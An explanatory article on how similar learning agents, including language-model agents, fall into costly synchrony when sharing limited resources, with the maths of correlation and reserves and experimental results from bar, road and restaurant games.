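# Randomisation and distributed limits for preventing unwanted synchrony among learning agents

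## What unwanted synchrony is and why similar agents fall into it

Agents are synchronised when their choices or timing coincide more often than they would if each acted independently at the same average rates. This does harm when the agents share a resource with limited capacity, such as a power supply, a road or a server. Even if every agent acts sensibly on what it knows, the group may overload the resource in one hour and leave it half idle in the next.

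In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave groups of language-model agents a shared supply, standing for energy, bandwidth or computing power. In one comparison, four agents shared a supply that could serve two. In each round, the agents had no contact with each other while deciding whether to request one unit, and then all learned how many had asked. Four agents tossing fair coins would have asked for too much in 31.25% of rounds. Groups built on smaller models did so in 53.8% of rounds, and groups built on larger models in 72.5%.

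A resource's capacity is the amount of demand it can serve in one round or period, here two units. Overload is demand above capacity. A learning agent, or learner, changes its choices based on how earlier ones turned out, and may be a program, a firm or a commuter. A common signal is information that many agents receive in the same form, such as a price, a status report or a traffic tip. In this experiment, it was a list of how many agents had asked in each of the last five to ten rounds.

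Overload alone does not prove synchrony, because it can come from too much demand on average as well as from requests that bunch together, and only the bunching is synchrony. The larger models overloaded a capacity of two in 72.5% of rounds. Each overload takes at least three requests, so they made at least 2.175 requests a round on average, more than the supply could meet however evenly they spread them. In another group, three agents whose prompts told them to be optimistic about crowding overloaded a one-unit supply in 89% of rounds, although their choices were almost uncorrelated. The comparison between small and large models is also rough, because the runs differed in prompts and in the method of adding randomness as well as in model size, Mori and Johnson give no error bars, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

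### The bar and the minority game

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, for the music. The evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They don't confer, and their only information is past attendance. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd.

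Arthur simulated the problem by giving each agent a few forecasting rules drawn at random from a pool of several dozen. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another the figure from two weeks back. Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance converged to 60 in every experiment, though no agent was aiming for that number. Attendance corrected itself because when most of the rules in use forecast a crowd for some time, few people came, and the rules that forecast low attendance were then rated more accurate.

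This depends on variety in the agents' rules. Arthur noted that if every rule could only forecast fewer than 60, all 100 agents would show up every time, and he left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents shared one set of rules. In his model, agents with the same rules and the same attendance record would score the rules alike and all follow the one with the best score, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week, unless rules tied.

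Three years later, the physicists Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each pick side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point. The common signal is the record of which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy is a lookup table that assigns a side to each of the 2^M possible records. Each player holds a few randomly drawn tables and plays the one that would have scored best so far. With 1001 players, the best possible round has 500 winners and the worst has one, so the size of the swings in attendance around the halfway mark measures waste.

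The swings shrank as Challet and Zhang lengthened the players' memory from 6 rounds to 8 and then 10. Variety seems to be the reason here too. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, a later simulation study, found that players as a group do better than random choosers when 2^(M+1), where M is the memory length in rounds, is roughly the number of players times the number of tables each one holds. For 1001 players with five tables each, the best memory is therefore about 11 rounds. With much shorter memories, there are too few distinct tables for that many players, and many of them end up acting alike.

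Challet and Zhang also deliberately made players more alike by periodically replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When each copy had a chance of receiving one new table, the swings fell over time and then levelled off. When the copying was exact, the population filled with clones and Challet and Zhang saw "tremendous waste", which they show in a plot but give no number for. This happened even though the clones were not perfectly identical, since each newcomer started with its scores at zero.

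### Three forms of synchrony

The agents may swing together between options. If a bar was quiet last week, everyone goes this week, finds it crowded, and stays home the week after. Drivers who choose between two roads based on yesterday's travel times can do the same.

Agents may also settle on the same option and stay there. Suppose a status page lists one of ten equal servers as the fastest, and every program sends its jobs to that one. If no program tries another server, none finds out that the other nine are now idle. This form of synchrony is easy to miss in data, because agents that never change their choice show no correlation within a single run. It appears only across repeated runs, when the status page lists different servers and the whole group chooses whichever one is listed.

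Similar agents may also act at the same moment. A thousand programs that each fetch an update once an hour are a light load if they are spread over the hour and a heavy one if they all start on the hour. The best-known worry of this sort concerns financial markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. It notes that trading programs with similar strategies may all try to sell at once when they read the same signal. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it, so the crash is a useful illustration of the danger but weaker evidence for the mechanism.

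### Why identical agents cannot take different roles

Agents that are exact copies of one another cannot divide themselves up to avoid crowding, even if they are clever enough to foresee it. The result goes back to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who in 1980 studied whether anonymous processors connected in a ring could choose a leader. Anonymous processors run the same program and have no names or numbers to tell them apart. Itai and Rodeh retell her argument for a ring of four in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so if one becomes leader, the one opposite does too. The program therefore either produces two leaders or never finishes.

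*Leader election*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed computing, gives the general proof by induction on rounds. If matching processors start a round in the same state and receive the same messages, a deterministic program moves them to the same next state, and the same holds in every later round. Learning does not break the symmetry, because a learning rule is also a deterministic program, so two copies with the same history learn the same thing.

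Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested this on trained neural networks with a game in which two players each pick one of two actions and score only if the actions differ. A single deterministic policy shared by both players scores zero however long it trains. The comparison systems scored about 0.5, the same as two players choosing at random. In the new method, each agent drew a random number and showed it to the other, and the ranking of the numbers affected what each agent took into account. Sharing the numbers in this way raised success to 1.0. The method was brittle, though, and a version trained with two players and three actions failed when a third player joined.

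Identical agents act alike unless something makes them differ. One source of difference is outside assignment, as when a scheduler hands out slots or each processor has a serial number and the highest one wins. Another is different inputs. A third is randomness, provided that it is private. A private draw is a random number that only one agent receives. A common draw gives all agents the same number, so identical agents remain identical. Independent randomisation means that each agent decides by its own draw, unrelated to the draws of the others.

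In Itai and Rodeh's simplest method, each remaining processor decides at random whether to stand as a candidate, the ring counts the candidates, and the procedure repeats until exactly one stands. The average number of repetitions stays below 2.72 for a ring of any size. Randomness cannot guarantee a deadline, though, because the draws may keep matching for any length of time.

Angluin's result applies to identical agents running in lockstep, and few real agents meet those conditions. One may receive its data a second late, and another may have a slightly different history. But agents with slightly different inputs can still make the same choices, and most groups of similar agents are neither identical nor unrelated.

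### What a little correlation does to total demand

A single number, r, can describe that middle ground. It is the correlation between the choices of any two agents: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always match. Let each of N agents request one unit with probability p. Average total demand is then Np whatever the value of r. Each agent's own choice has variance p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds a covariance of r p(1 − p). Mori and Johnson add these up to get

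Variance of total demand = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

For El Farol, with N = 100 and p = 0.6, average attendance is 60 in every row below.

| Correlation r | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 48 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 262 | 16 |
| 1 | 2400 | 49 |

A correlation of 0.01, too small for anyone to notice by watching two agents, doubles the variance because of the factor (N − 1). Similarity that is harmless among five agents can therefore do serious harm among five thousand. At r = 0, attendance exceeds 70 on fewer than 2 nights in 100. At r = 0.1, it exceeds 70 on about 1 night in 4, if attendance roughly follows a bell curve. At r = 1, either everybody comes or nobody does.

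Correlation among agents reliably widens the spread of demand, but whether it also makes overloads more frequent depends on the number of agents, the capacity, and how likely each agent is to use the resource. Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation makes overload more likely, which holds for the small groups they studied but not in general. Suppose 100 agents share a resource with room for 40, and each uses it with probability p = 0.4. Independent agents exceed the limit in about 46% of rounds, usually by a handful. Perfectly correlated agents exceed it in only 40% of rounds, but by 60 each time. In a power grid or a server, the damage often comes from the size of the excess.

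### When synchrony is wanted

In other settings agents ought to match. Drivers should all keep to the same side of the road, and devices that exchange data should all use the same format. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on the United States' rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles, and another on India's rule of pulling left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Making these agents choose sides at random would not fix this. Breaking up synchrony is desirable only when an option gets worse as more agents take it, as at El Farol, rather than better.

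### Two families of remedy

Hammond and colleagues raise the problem of unwanted synchrony in AI because they expect that, if current trends continue, many agents will run on a few similar models, since few developers can afford to train the best ones. Agents built on the same model would share its biases and mistakes. Hammond and colleagues also note that newer developers had recently produced competitive models more cheaply. For the most important systems, they suggest that regulators might have to stagger model updates or limit the size and frequency of learning updates.

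Those suggestions belong to two families. With randomisation, each agent draws its option at random or adds a random delay, known as jitter, before it acts. This lowers r, but some spread always remains. Even at r = 0, El Farol has more than 60 visitors on 46% of nights, unless people go less often and leave some room unused.

A distributed limit restricts each agent separately, for example by capping the quantity it takes, its request rate or how often it switches. Such a limit can reduce the effect of agents acting together without making them any less alike. If each of 100 perfectly correlated agents may take only half a unit, demand peaks at 50 and never reaches a capacity of 60, but average use falls from 60 to 30. Some limits do not break up synchronised behaviour. If each agent may switch options only once in ten rounds, identical agents left to themselves will still all switch in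 the same round.

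## How to detect synchrony and measure its cost

Randomisation and distributed limits both have downsides even when they work, so it is worth first finding out whether the agents are synchronised and how much harm that does. This requires a record of which agent chose what, a calculation of what agents choosing independently at the same rates would have done, and a way to convert the difference into lost output or time.

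### From a record of choices to a cost

The record should include every agent's choice in every round and the information the agent had when it chose. An analyst can then calculate each agent's average rate, which is the share of rounds in which it picked a given option, and the spread, which is the variance across rounds in the number of agents that picked that option.

Average rates cannot reveal synchrony, because they can be the same whether or not agents act together. Suppose 50 commuters each take road A on half of all mornings and road B on the rest. If each tosses a coin every morning, road A usually carries between 20 and 30 of them. If they all take A on even dates and B on odd ones, one road carries all 50 every day.

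So the next step is to compare the spread with that of independent agents at the same rates. If agent i has rate p_i, independence implies a variance equal to the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over all agents, or Np(1 − p) when they share one rate p. Rearranging the variance formula from the first section then gives the correlation:

r = (observed variance ÷ independent variance − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

Researchers sometimes convert the correlation r into an effective number of independent agents, N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market, where traders bet on future events, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 among such forecasters, which also gives 1.4. Mixing different models lowered the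 correlation to 0.40, which raised the effective number to 2.2.

Counting unanimous rounds is simpler in small groups. If N independent agents each act with probability p, they all do the same thing with probability p^N + (1 − p)^N, which is 21% for four agents at p = 1/3. In an experiment reported in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), all four agents in a group were shown the same irrelevant identifier, and 91% of one model's groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected if the agents had acted independently at the observed rates.

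When there are many options, a more practical measure is the agreement rate, the probability that two agents give the same answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from a partner. Two people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of the same model, even though the models often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure.

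Some of the excess spread may be due to chance. This can be tested by shuffling each agent's choices among the rounds independently and recomputing the spread. Shuffling keeps each agent's average rate but removes any link between the timing of different agents' choices, so if few of a thousand shuffles produce a spread as large as the observed one, chance is a poor explanation. Agents may also coincide for an ordinary reason, as when households all cook at six. Repeating the calculation separately for each hour of the day shows how much synchrony remains beyond the daily routine.

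The last step is to convert the excess into a loss. For a resource with fixed capacity, the loss is demand that goes unserved while places stand empty. Suppose 100 people each go to the El Farol bar with probability 0.6, and the bar turns away anyone above 60. If someone assigned the places, the bar would serve 60 people a night. Independent visitors fill about 58 places on average, because fewer than 60 people come on some nights. Perfectly correlated visitors fill 36 on average, because they all stay at home on 40% of nights. Synchrony therefore leaves about 22 more places empty per night than independent choice, which itself leaves about two empty. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the loss similarly for simulated servers, as jobs left uncompleted.

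### How agents correlate without contact

Two agents' choices can be correlated even if the agents never observe each other. Suppose a common signal takes one of two values at random, and each agent requests the resource with probability 0.6 after one value and 0.4 after the other, using its own private draw. Among rounds with the same signal, the agents' choices are independent. Over all rounds, their requests are correlated because the signal raises and lowers both probabilities together.

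The covariance between two agents equals the variance of that changing probability, which is 0.1² = 0.01. Dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives a correlation of r = 0.04. Among 100 agents, this weak response to the signal multiplies the variance of total demand by about five. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, r rises to 0.64.

The record should therefore include what each agent knew. If r is high over all rounds but close to zero among rounds with the same signal, the correlation comes from the signal, and changing or withholding it may help more than keeping the agents apart.

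A test for copying would miss synchrony that comes from similar inputs. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding, in which investors follow one another, and found that language-model agents relied mostly on private information. Such agents could still all sell at once if their separate sources carried the same news.

### Two roads and four broadcasts

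*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, September 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates most of these measures. Fifty agents commute every morning on one of two identical roads. A road that carries n of N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so the trip takes everyone 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road.

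Each agent was a separate call to gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, run without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, a sentence on how much the agent minded slow journeys, the road it took and its travel time on each of the previous five days, and the day's traffic broadcast. It also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. Agents could not see each other's choices or exchange messages.

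The four conditions differed only in the broadcast. Groups received no broadcast, yesterday's travel times on both roads, a tip naming the less crowded road, or the same tip with a warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so the named road might become congested. Ezaki and colleagues ran each condition for 60 rounds from each of ten seeds (random starting set-ups), for a total of 40 runs and 118,000 decisions. Because agents in one run affect each other's travel times, the researchers treated the run, rather than the agent, as the unit of evidence.

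Imbalance is how far a road's share of commuters is from one half, on average. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 when everyone takes the same road. Switching is the average fraction of agents who change roads from one round to the next. The table gives medians over the ten runs, with two reference cases below.

| Broadcast | Imbalance | Switching | Mean travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.99 | 96 |
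| Yesterday's travel times | 0.23 | 0.66 | 71 |
| Tip | 0.13 | 0.71 | 64 |
| Tip and warning | 0.47 | 0.07 | 95 |
| *Independent coin flips* | 0.06 | 0.50 | 60.8 |
| *Even split* | 0 | – | 60 |

Without a broadcast, the agents had only their own travel times to go on, but the crowd still moved back and forth between the roads. In one run, the agents split 29 to 21 in the second round. All 29 on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the next split was 2 to 48. After that, nearly everyone changed roads every morning. The agents moved together without a common signal because similar agents reacted alike to similar delays.

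The warning produced almost the same imbalance with hardly any switching. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road. At a split of 47 to 3, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten of these runs to round 100, and the imbalance lasted in every one. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, though such statements do not prove how the model reached its choice. If the agents did expect others to follow the tip, they made that forecast false every day by avoiding the road themselves.

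The current message influenced the agents' choices more than habit did. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with travel times at round 31, between 96% and 100% of the agents chose the formerly empty road the next morning. Travel times stayed at 94 to 100 minutes in that round because the jam had moved to the other road, then settled at 67 to 74. Tracking only imbalance would have shown no change in round 31, even though switching jumped to about 0.9.

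The effect of a broadcast also depends on the agents that receive it. Ezaki and colleagues ran the same game with simple simulated learners, which estimate each road's travel time from experience and usually choose the faster one. Without a broadcast, these learners stayed near balance and took 61 minutes. Broadcasting the previous day's travel times made them swing between the roads and take 91 minutes, although the same information had helped the language-model agents.

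### Separating a lasting bias from swings

The cost of any pattern of choices in this game follows from the travel-time rule. Let p be the share of commuters on road A in one round. They take 20 + 80p minutes and the others take 20 + 80(1 − p), so the average commuter takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)[20 + 80(1 − p)] = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²] = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)²

Over many rounds, the average of (p − 1/2)² is the squared distance of the mean share from one half, plus the variance of the share. Hence

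Mean travel time = 60 + 160[(mean share − 1/2)² + variance of the share]

The squared distance measures a lasting bias towards one road, and the variance measures swings from round to round. For 50 coin flippers, the mean share is 1/2 and the variance is 0.25/50 = 0.005. This variance adds 0.8 minutes, which gives the 60.8 minutes in the table.

For the groups without a broadcast, road A's mean share is close to one half, so nearly all of their 36 extra minutes come from swings in that share. Dividing 36 by 160 gives a variance of about 0.23, which is about 45 times the variance from coin flips. The formula for r then gives a correlation of about 0.9 between any two agents' choices.

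The same calculation on a single run of a warned group finds almost no synchrony. Since 96% of the agents take one road, independent agents choosing it at the same rate would also nearly all be there every day. The share's variance within a run averaged about 0.0012, against 0.0007 for such independent agents. As with the programs that all send their jobs to one server, the synchrony appears only when runs are compared, in this case because the crowd can settle on either road. A test therefore needs several runs, or days on which the common signal differs.

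Ezaki and colleagues applied the formula to a different share, the fraction of agents who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. The formula still holds because the share on one road is one minus the share on the other, but the cost divides differently.

| Broadcast | Share choosing yesterday's quieter road | Minutes from bias | Minutes from swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 34 | 0.1 |
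| Yesterday's travel times | 0.69 | 6 | 5 |
| Tip | 0.54 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip and warning | 0.04 | 34 | 0.2 |

These are averages over runs rather than medians, so they do not add up exactly to the earlier travel times. The back-and-forth in groups without a broadcast now counts as bias, since agents overreact to yesterday's traffic by the same amount every day. Nearly everyone in these groups rushes to the quieter road, while nearly everyone in the warned groups avoids it, and both lose about the same amount of time. Anyone who reports such a split should say which share it uses, because the same loss can count as "bias" under one share and "swings" under another.

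### Warning only some of the agents

The two opposite reactions can partly cancel. Ezaki and colleagues gave the tip and warning to some agents in a group of 20 and the previous day's travel times to the rest. Mean travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five agents warned, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. In groups of 50, the best result was 63.5 minutes, with 12 agents warned.

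About 70% of the agents who see travel times choose the road that was quieter yesterday, compared with about 4% of warned agents. If these rates stay the same when the two groups are mixed, warning 30% of the agents would bring the average share choosing that road to about half, which is close to where the best results occurred.

However, the agents were still not independent when the average was right. With 12 of 50 warned, the imbalance was 0.13, about twice the 0.06 expected from independent agents with the same average. Agents within each part of the group may still have moved together, or the mixing may have changed their habits over time. The results don't show which explanation is correct, and each data point comes from only three to five runs.

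### Other models and settings

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, small models from Anthropic and Google, did badly even with the bare tip, at about 86 and 79 minutes. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini because, in the decomposition, two larger effects partly offset each other. For Claude, the time lost to bias rose by 12.5 minutes as more agents avoided the named road, while the time lost to swings fell by 9.8. For Gemini, the rise was 10.7 minutes and the fall was 5.4. Neither model met Ezaki and colleagues' criteria for a frozen run, which are high imbalance, low switching and the same majority road for at least ten rounds in a row.

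More reasoning shortened travel times with one model and lengthened them with another. With low or medium reasoning, gpt-5.4-mini no longer froze, and warned groups took 70 and 75 minutes instead of 91.5. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, took 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning when it answered without reasoning. At its default setting, medium reasoning, it froze in all ten runs, and travel time reached 92 minutes even with only the tip. gpt-5.4-mini still froze in all five warned runs when its temperature parameter was raised from 0.7 to 1.0. Results from one model or setting therefore don't reliably predict results from another, and a group needs a new test whenever its model changes.

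### Groups with people in them

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve rooms of 20, for 40 rounds. Players in half of the rooms received the previous day's travel times, and players in the other half received the tip and warning. Their mean travel times were 62.0 and 61.8 minutes respectively, while 20 independent coin flippers would average 62.0. GPT groups of the same size took 73 and 96 minutes.

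People stayed near balance even though most said the broadcast influenced them. One likely reason is that they differed from each other. Some usually followed the broadcast and others usually went against it, and each person's habit in the first half of the game predicted their habit in the second half well. The spread of these habits was about three times what it would be if identical people chose at random, while the spread for the GPT agents was no larger than identical choosers would produce. The experiment does not isolate this explanation, and the comparison is also loose because people earned a bonus for short journeys and their instructions did not ask them to think about others' reactions.

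Another 240 people shared 24 rooms with GPT agents, and every room had the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were automated but not how many.

| Agents among 20 players | Room average (minutes) | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The agents kept avoiding the named road, and people gradually took it. With 15 agents in the room, people chose it 91% of the time. Five people were too few to balance 15 agents on the other road, but the rooms came close to the best split that the agents' choices allowed.

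Measuring only the room average would miss most of this effect. With ten agents, the average is close to that of an all-human room, but agents already lose nine minutes more than people on every journey. With fifteen, the gap is 37 minutes. The size of the effect is clearer than its statistical significance. Imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight sets of rooms, which gives p = 0.004 if the sets are independent. However, players for some sets were recruited in the same sessions, and counting those linked sets as one leaves too few units to reach the usual 5% threshold.

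### The same state in different words

The two-road experiment changed what agents knew. The same team's *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) suggests that the way software describes a state can also determine whether agents align. In its group experiments, run in July 2026, 17 agents sit at points on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent reads a description of where the others are relative to itself and chooses to advance, stay or move back. The agents have no memory and are not told to join the others.

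The software described the positions in one of three ways: as six summary numbers, as a histogram with 24 bins labelled by their centres, or as the same histogram with bins labelled by their intervals. Starting positions and rules of motion were the same for all three. To measure alignment, Ezaki and colleagues treated each position as an arrow from the centre of the circle and took the length of the average arrow. This length is 1 when all agents stand at one point and 0 when they are spread evenly. For seventeen independent random positions, it would average about 0.2.

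With the longer of two step lengths, gpt-5.4-mini agents averaged 0.996 with the summary numbers, but 0.73 and 0.51 with the two histograms. All six runs with the summary passed 0.9, the threshold set in advance for alignment, and no histogram run did. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the reverse, aligning in all six runs with either histogram and in none with the summary. With the shorter step, GPT's pattern was the same and Claude's was weaker.

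A low score on this measure does not guarantee that the agents are spread out, because two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle also score 0. GPT agents with interval labels often formed such groups. Ezaki and colleagues used an additional measure to detect them.

In a running group, different descriptions soon lead to different positions, which makes later choices hard to compare. Ezaki and colleagues therefore froze 48 states and showed each to the model repeatedly in all three forms. They measured how far the probabilities of the three actions shifted, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. Changing the description shifted GPT's probabilities by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.09 when the same description was repeated. Even switching between the two histograms, which contain the same numbers, shifted the probabilities by 0.29. Claude's and Gemini's responses to the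 same state also changed with the form of the description.

This replay method suits any group of software agents whose inputs are recorded, because it separates changes in how the agents respond from changes in their situation. It does not by itself predict the group's behaviour. The clearest contrast was between groups given a summary and groups given a histogram, but these differed in information as well as layout. Nobody has yet shown that layout alone can switch a whole group between alignment and disorder. The agents also shared no resource, so their alignment caused no harm.

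### What the laboratory results leave open

These experiments show that synchrony can arise and cause large losses, but not how often it arises among deployed agents. The roads were identical, feedback came every round, and every agent in an all-agent group ran on the same model. The prompts invited agents to anticipate each other, which may have encouraged avoidance. Deployed agents usually differ in their tasks, tools and histories, and their owners can replace an agent that keeps doing badly. Any of these could weaken the effect, although a shared data feed or a popular default prompt could strengthen it.

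It is also unclear how much a mixture of models protects against synchrony. A mixture helped Begin's forecasters, but *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that two highly capable models from different companies acted more alike than two weaker models from the same company. That evidence comes entirely from simulated financial markets, and the study notes that real markets could amplify or dampen the effect.

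There is little field evidence of synchrony. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* notes that financial regulators have warned of herding caused by generative AI, but that empirical evidence remains scarce. Ballestero and colleagues cite one field study, by Cao and colleagues (2026), which found signs of herding in cryptocurrency markets. Logs from deployed systems are harder to interpret than laboratory runs because real events also change demand. A wave of sell orders after bad news may be synchrony, a sensible response to the news, or both. Withholding or delaying the common signal for a random subset of agents would help separate the two.

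## How to set the odds when agents choose at random

The simplest remedy for synchrony is for each of the N agents to use the resource with the same fixed probability p, drawing independently each round. The agents ignore earlier rounds, so news of a past outcome can't make them all react at once. Total demand still varies, but only as much as the number of heads in N independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so a designer can calculate the variation in advance.

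A natural choice for p is C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, because it makes average demand equal to capacity. Mori and Johnson use it as their benchmark. For the El Farol bar, C/N is 0.60, the value used so far. At that value, the bar overfills on nearly half of all nights even when visitors choose independently. A lower p creates a reserve, the gap between average demand and capacity.

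| p | Average demand | Nights with overload | Served per night | Turned away per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 65 | 83% | 59.6 | 5.4 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 46% | 58.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 13% | 54.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2% | 50.0 | 0.04 |

At p = 0.55, demand exceeds capacity on only about 13% of nights, but about five places a night are empty, compared with two at p = 0.60.

### How much reserve to keep

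The right reserve depends on how much harm excess demand does. Suppose that serving one person gains one unit and turning one away loses c units. Raising p slightly will occasionally bring in one extra visitor. If the other 99 people have left room, the bar serves this visitor and gains one unit. If they have already filled the bar, it turns one more person away and loses c units. The two effects balance when the chance that the others have filled the bar is 1/(1 + c).

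With c = 1, that chance is 50%, and the best p is almost exactly 0.60. With c = 9, it is 10%, and the best p is about 0.54. If turning people away does no harm, everyone should come every night. If any overload does the full damage, for example by tripping a circuit breaker, the designer has to decide how often that may happen and choose the largest p that stays within that limit.

The independent-choice benchmark is the best average result that identical agents can reach when each chooses independently with the same probability. With c = 1, it is about 56 units a night, from 58.1 people served and 1.9 turned away. The coordinated maximum, the best result if someone could assign every agent its action, is 60.

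The odds that give agents the best scores may also overload the resource often. In Mori and Johnson's game, an agent wins a point if it requests a unit when there is enough for everyone who asks, or holds back when there is an overload. Otherwise it loses a point. When three agents share a supply of one unit and each requests it with probability p, the expected number of winners is 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. At those odds the supply is overloaded in 50% of rounds, compared with 25.9% at p = 1/3.

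### Larger groups need proportionally less

Suppose that 10,000 people share 6,000 places. At p = 0.60, the standard deviation of demand is 49, only ten times that of the small bar, although the group is a hundred times larger. To reduce overload to 13% of nights, p needs to fall only to about 0.5946. Average demand is then 54 below capacity, a reserve of 0.9%, compared with the 5 places out of 60, or 8.3%, that the small bar needed. If the large group used p = 0.55, it would leave about 500 places empty each night.

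As a rule of thumb,

Reserve ≈ z √[N p(1 − p)]

where z is about 1.1 for an overload on 13% of nights and 2.3 for an overload on 1%. The stricter standard requires 11 free places in the small bar and 114 in the large one. When capacity grows in proportion to the number of agents, the reserve grows only with the square root of that number, so as a share of capacity it shrinks with the square root.

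This saving disappears if the agents are even slightly correlated. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two of the 10,000 agents, the variance of demand rises about a hundredfold. Keeping overload at 13% then requires a reserve of around 550 places, or 9% of capacity, and adding more agents would hardly reduce that share.

A thin reserve also leaves little room for error in the count of agents. If 5% more people than expected share the small bar and still use p = 0.55, overload rises from 13% to about 30% of nights. In the large bar, with p = 0.5946, the same error raises average demand to 243 above capacity, and the bar is overloaded practically every night. Large groups therefore need an accurate and up-to-date value of C/N.

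### Choosing among many small places

Fixed odds work less well when each place holds only one agent. Suppose n agents each pick one of n such places at random. Any one agent misses a given place with probability 1 − 1/n, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. This is 35% for ten places and approaches 1/e as n grows. When n is large, about 37% of the places therefore stay empty, and the same share of agents get no place.

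That assumes a place still serves one agent when several arrive. If agents that collide block each other, as radio transmitters on one channel can, only agents that are alone at a place succeed. About 37% of places get exactly one visitor, so about 37% of agents succeed, whereas under the first assumption about 37% fail.

A larger group does not reduce the share of places left empty, because each place is still a small, separate resource that gets one visitor on average but often gets none or two. The share falls when places are merged. If agents choose at random among halls of ten places, about 12.5% of places stay empty, and with halls of 100 the figure is 4%. A company with many small servers could therefore lose much less capacity to random choice by putting them behind a few shared queues.

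### Learning from yesterday's crowd

Where merging is impossible, agents can use feedback to do better than random choice. Physicists and economists have studied this in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, in which N workers each walk to one of N restaurants for lunch. Each restaurant has one meal. If several workers arrive at the same restaurant, it serves one of them at random, and the rest go hungry because they have no time to walk elsewhere.

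*The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) reported that choosing at random every day beat some rules for learning from the day before. In *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2010), Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues compared several rules and found one that did considerably better than random choice.

| Rule that every worker follows | Restaurants in use |
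|---|---|
| Pick any restaurant at random | 63% |
| Pick at random, but favour restaurants with a better reputation | 58% |
| Pick at random among those that were empty yesterday | 46% |
| Return with probability 1/(yesterday's crowd), otherwise pick another at random | 80% |

Favouring the better restaurants crowds the top of the ranking and empties the bottom. Avoiding yesterday's crowds does even more harm because the list of empty restaurants is a common signal. If a share f of restaurants was in use yesterday, all N workers squeeze into the remaining (1 − f)N, which makes 1/(1 − f) workers per restaurant. The share in use today is then

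(1 − f)[1 − e^(−1/(1 − f))]

and this equals f when f is about 0.46.

The most successful rule uses only what a worker saw at one restaurant. If n workers met there, each returns with probability 1/n, so a worker who was alone always returns. On average, one worker returns from a group of any size.

A short calculation by Ghosh and colleagues explains the 80%. It assumes that no restaurant ever gets more than two visitors. Since there are N workers and N restaurants, the share x of empty restaurants must equal the share with two visitors. Each pair loses one worker on average, so xN workers move each day. They reach about a share x of the empty restaurants, which fills x² of all restaurants. Both members of a pair leave with probability 1/4, which empties x/4 of all restaurants, but movers refill a share x of those. The share of empty restaurants therefore stays constant when x² = (x/4)(1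 − x), which gives x = 0.2 and leaves 80% in use. In the simulations, crowds of three or more were rare enough for the estimate to hold.

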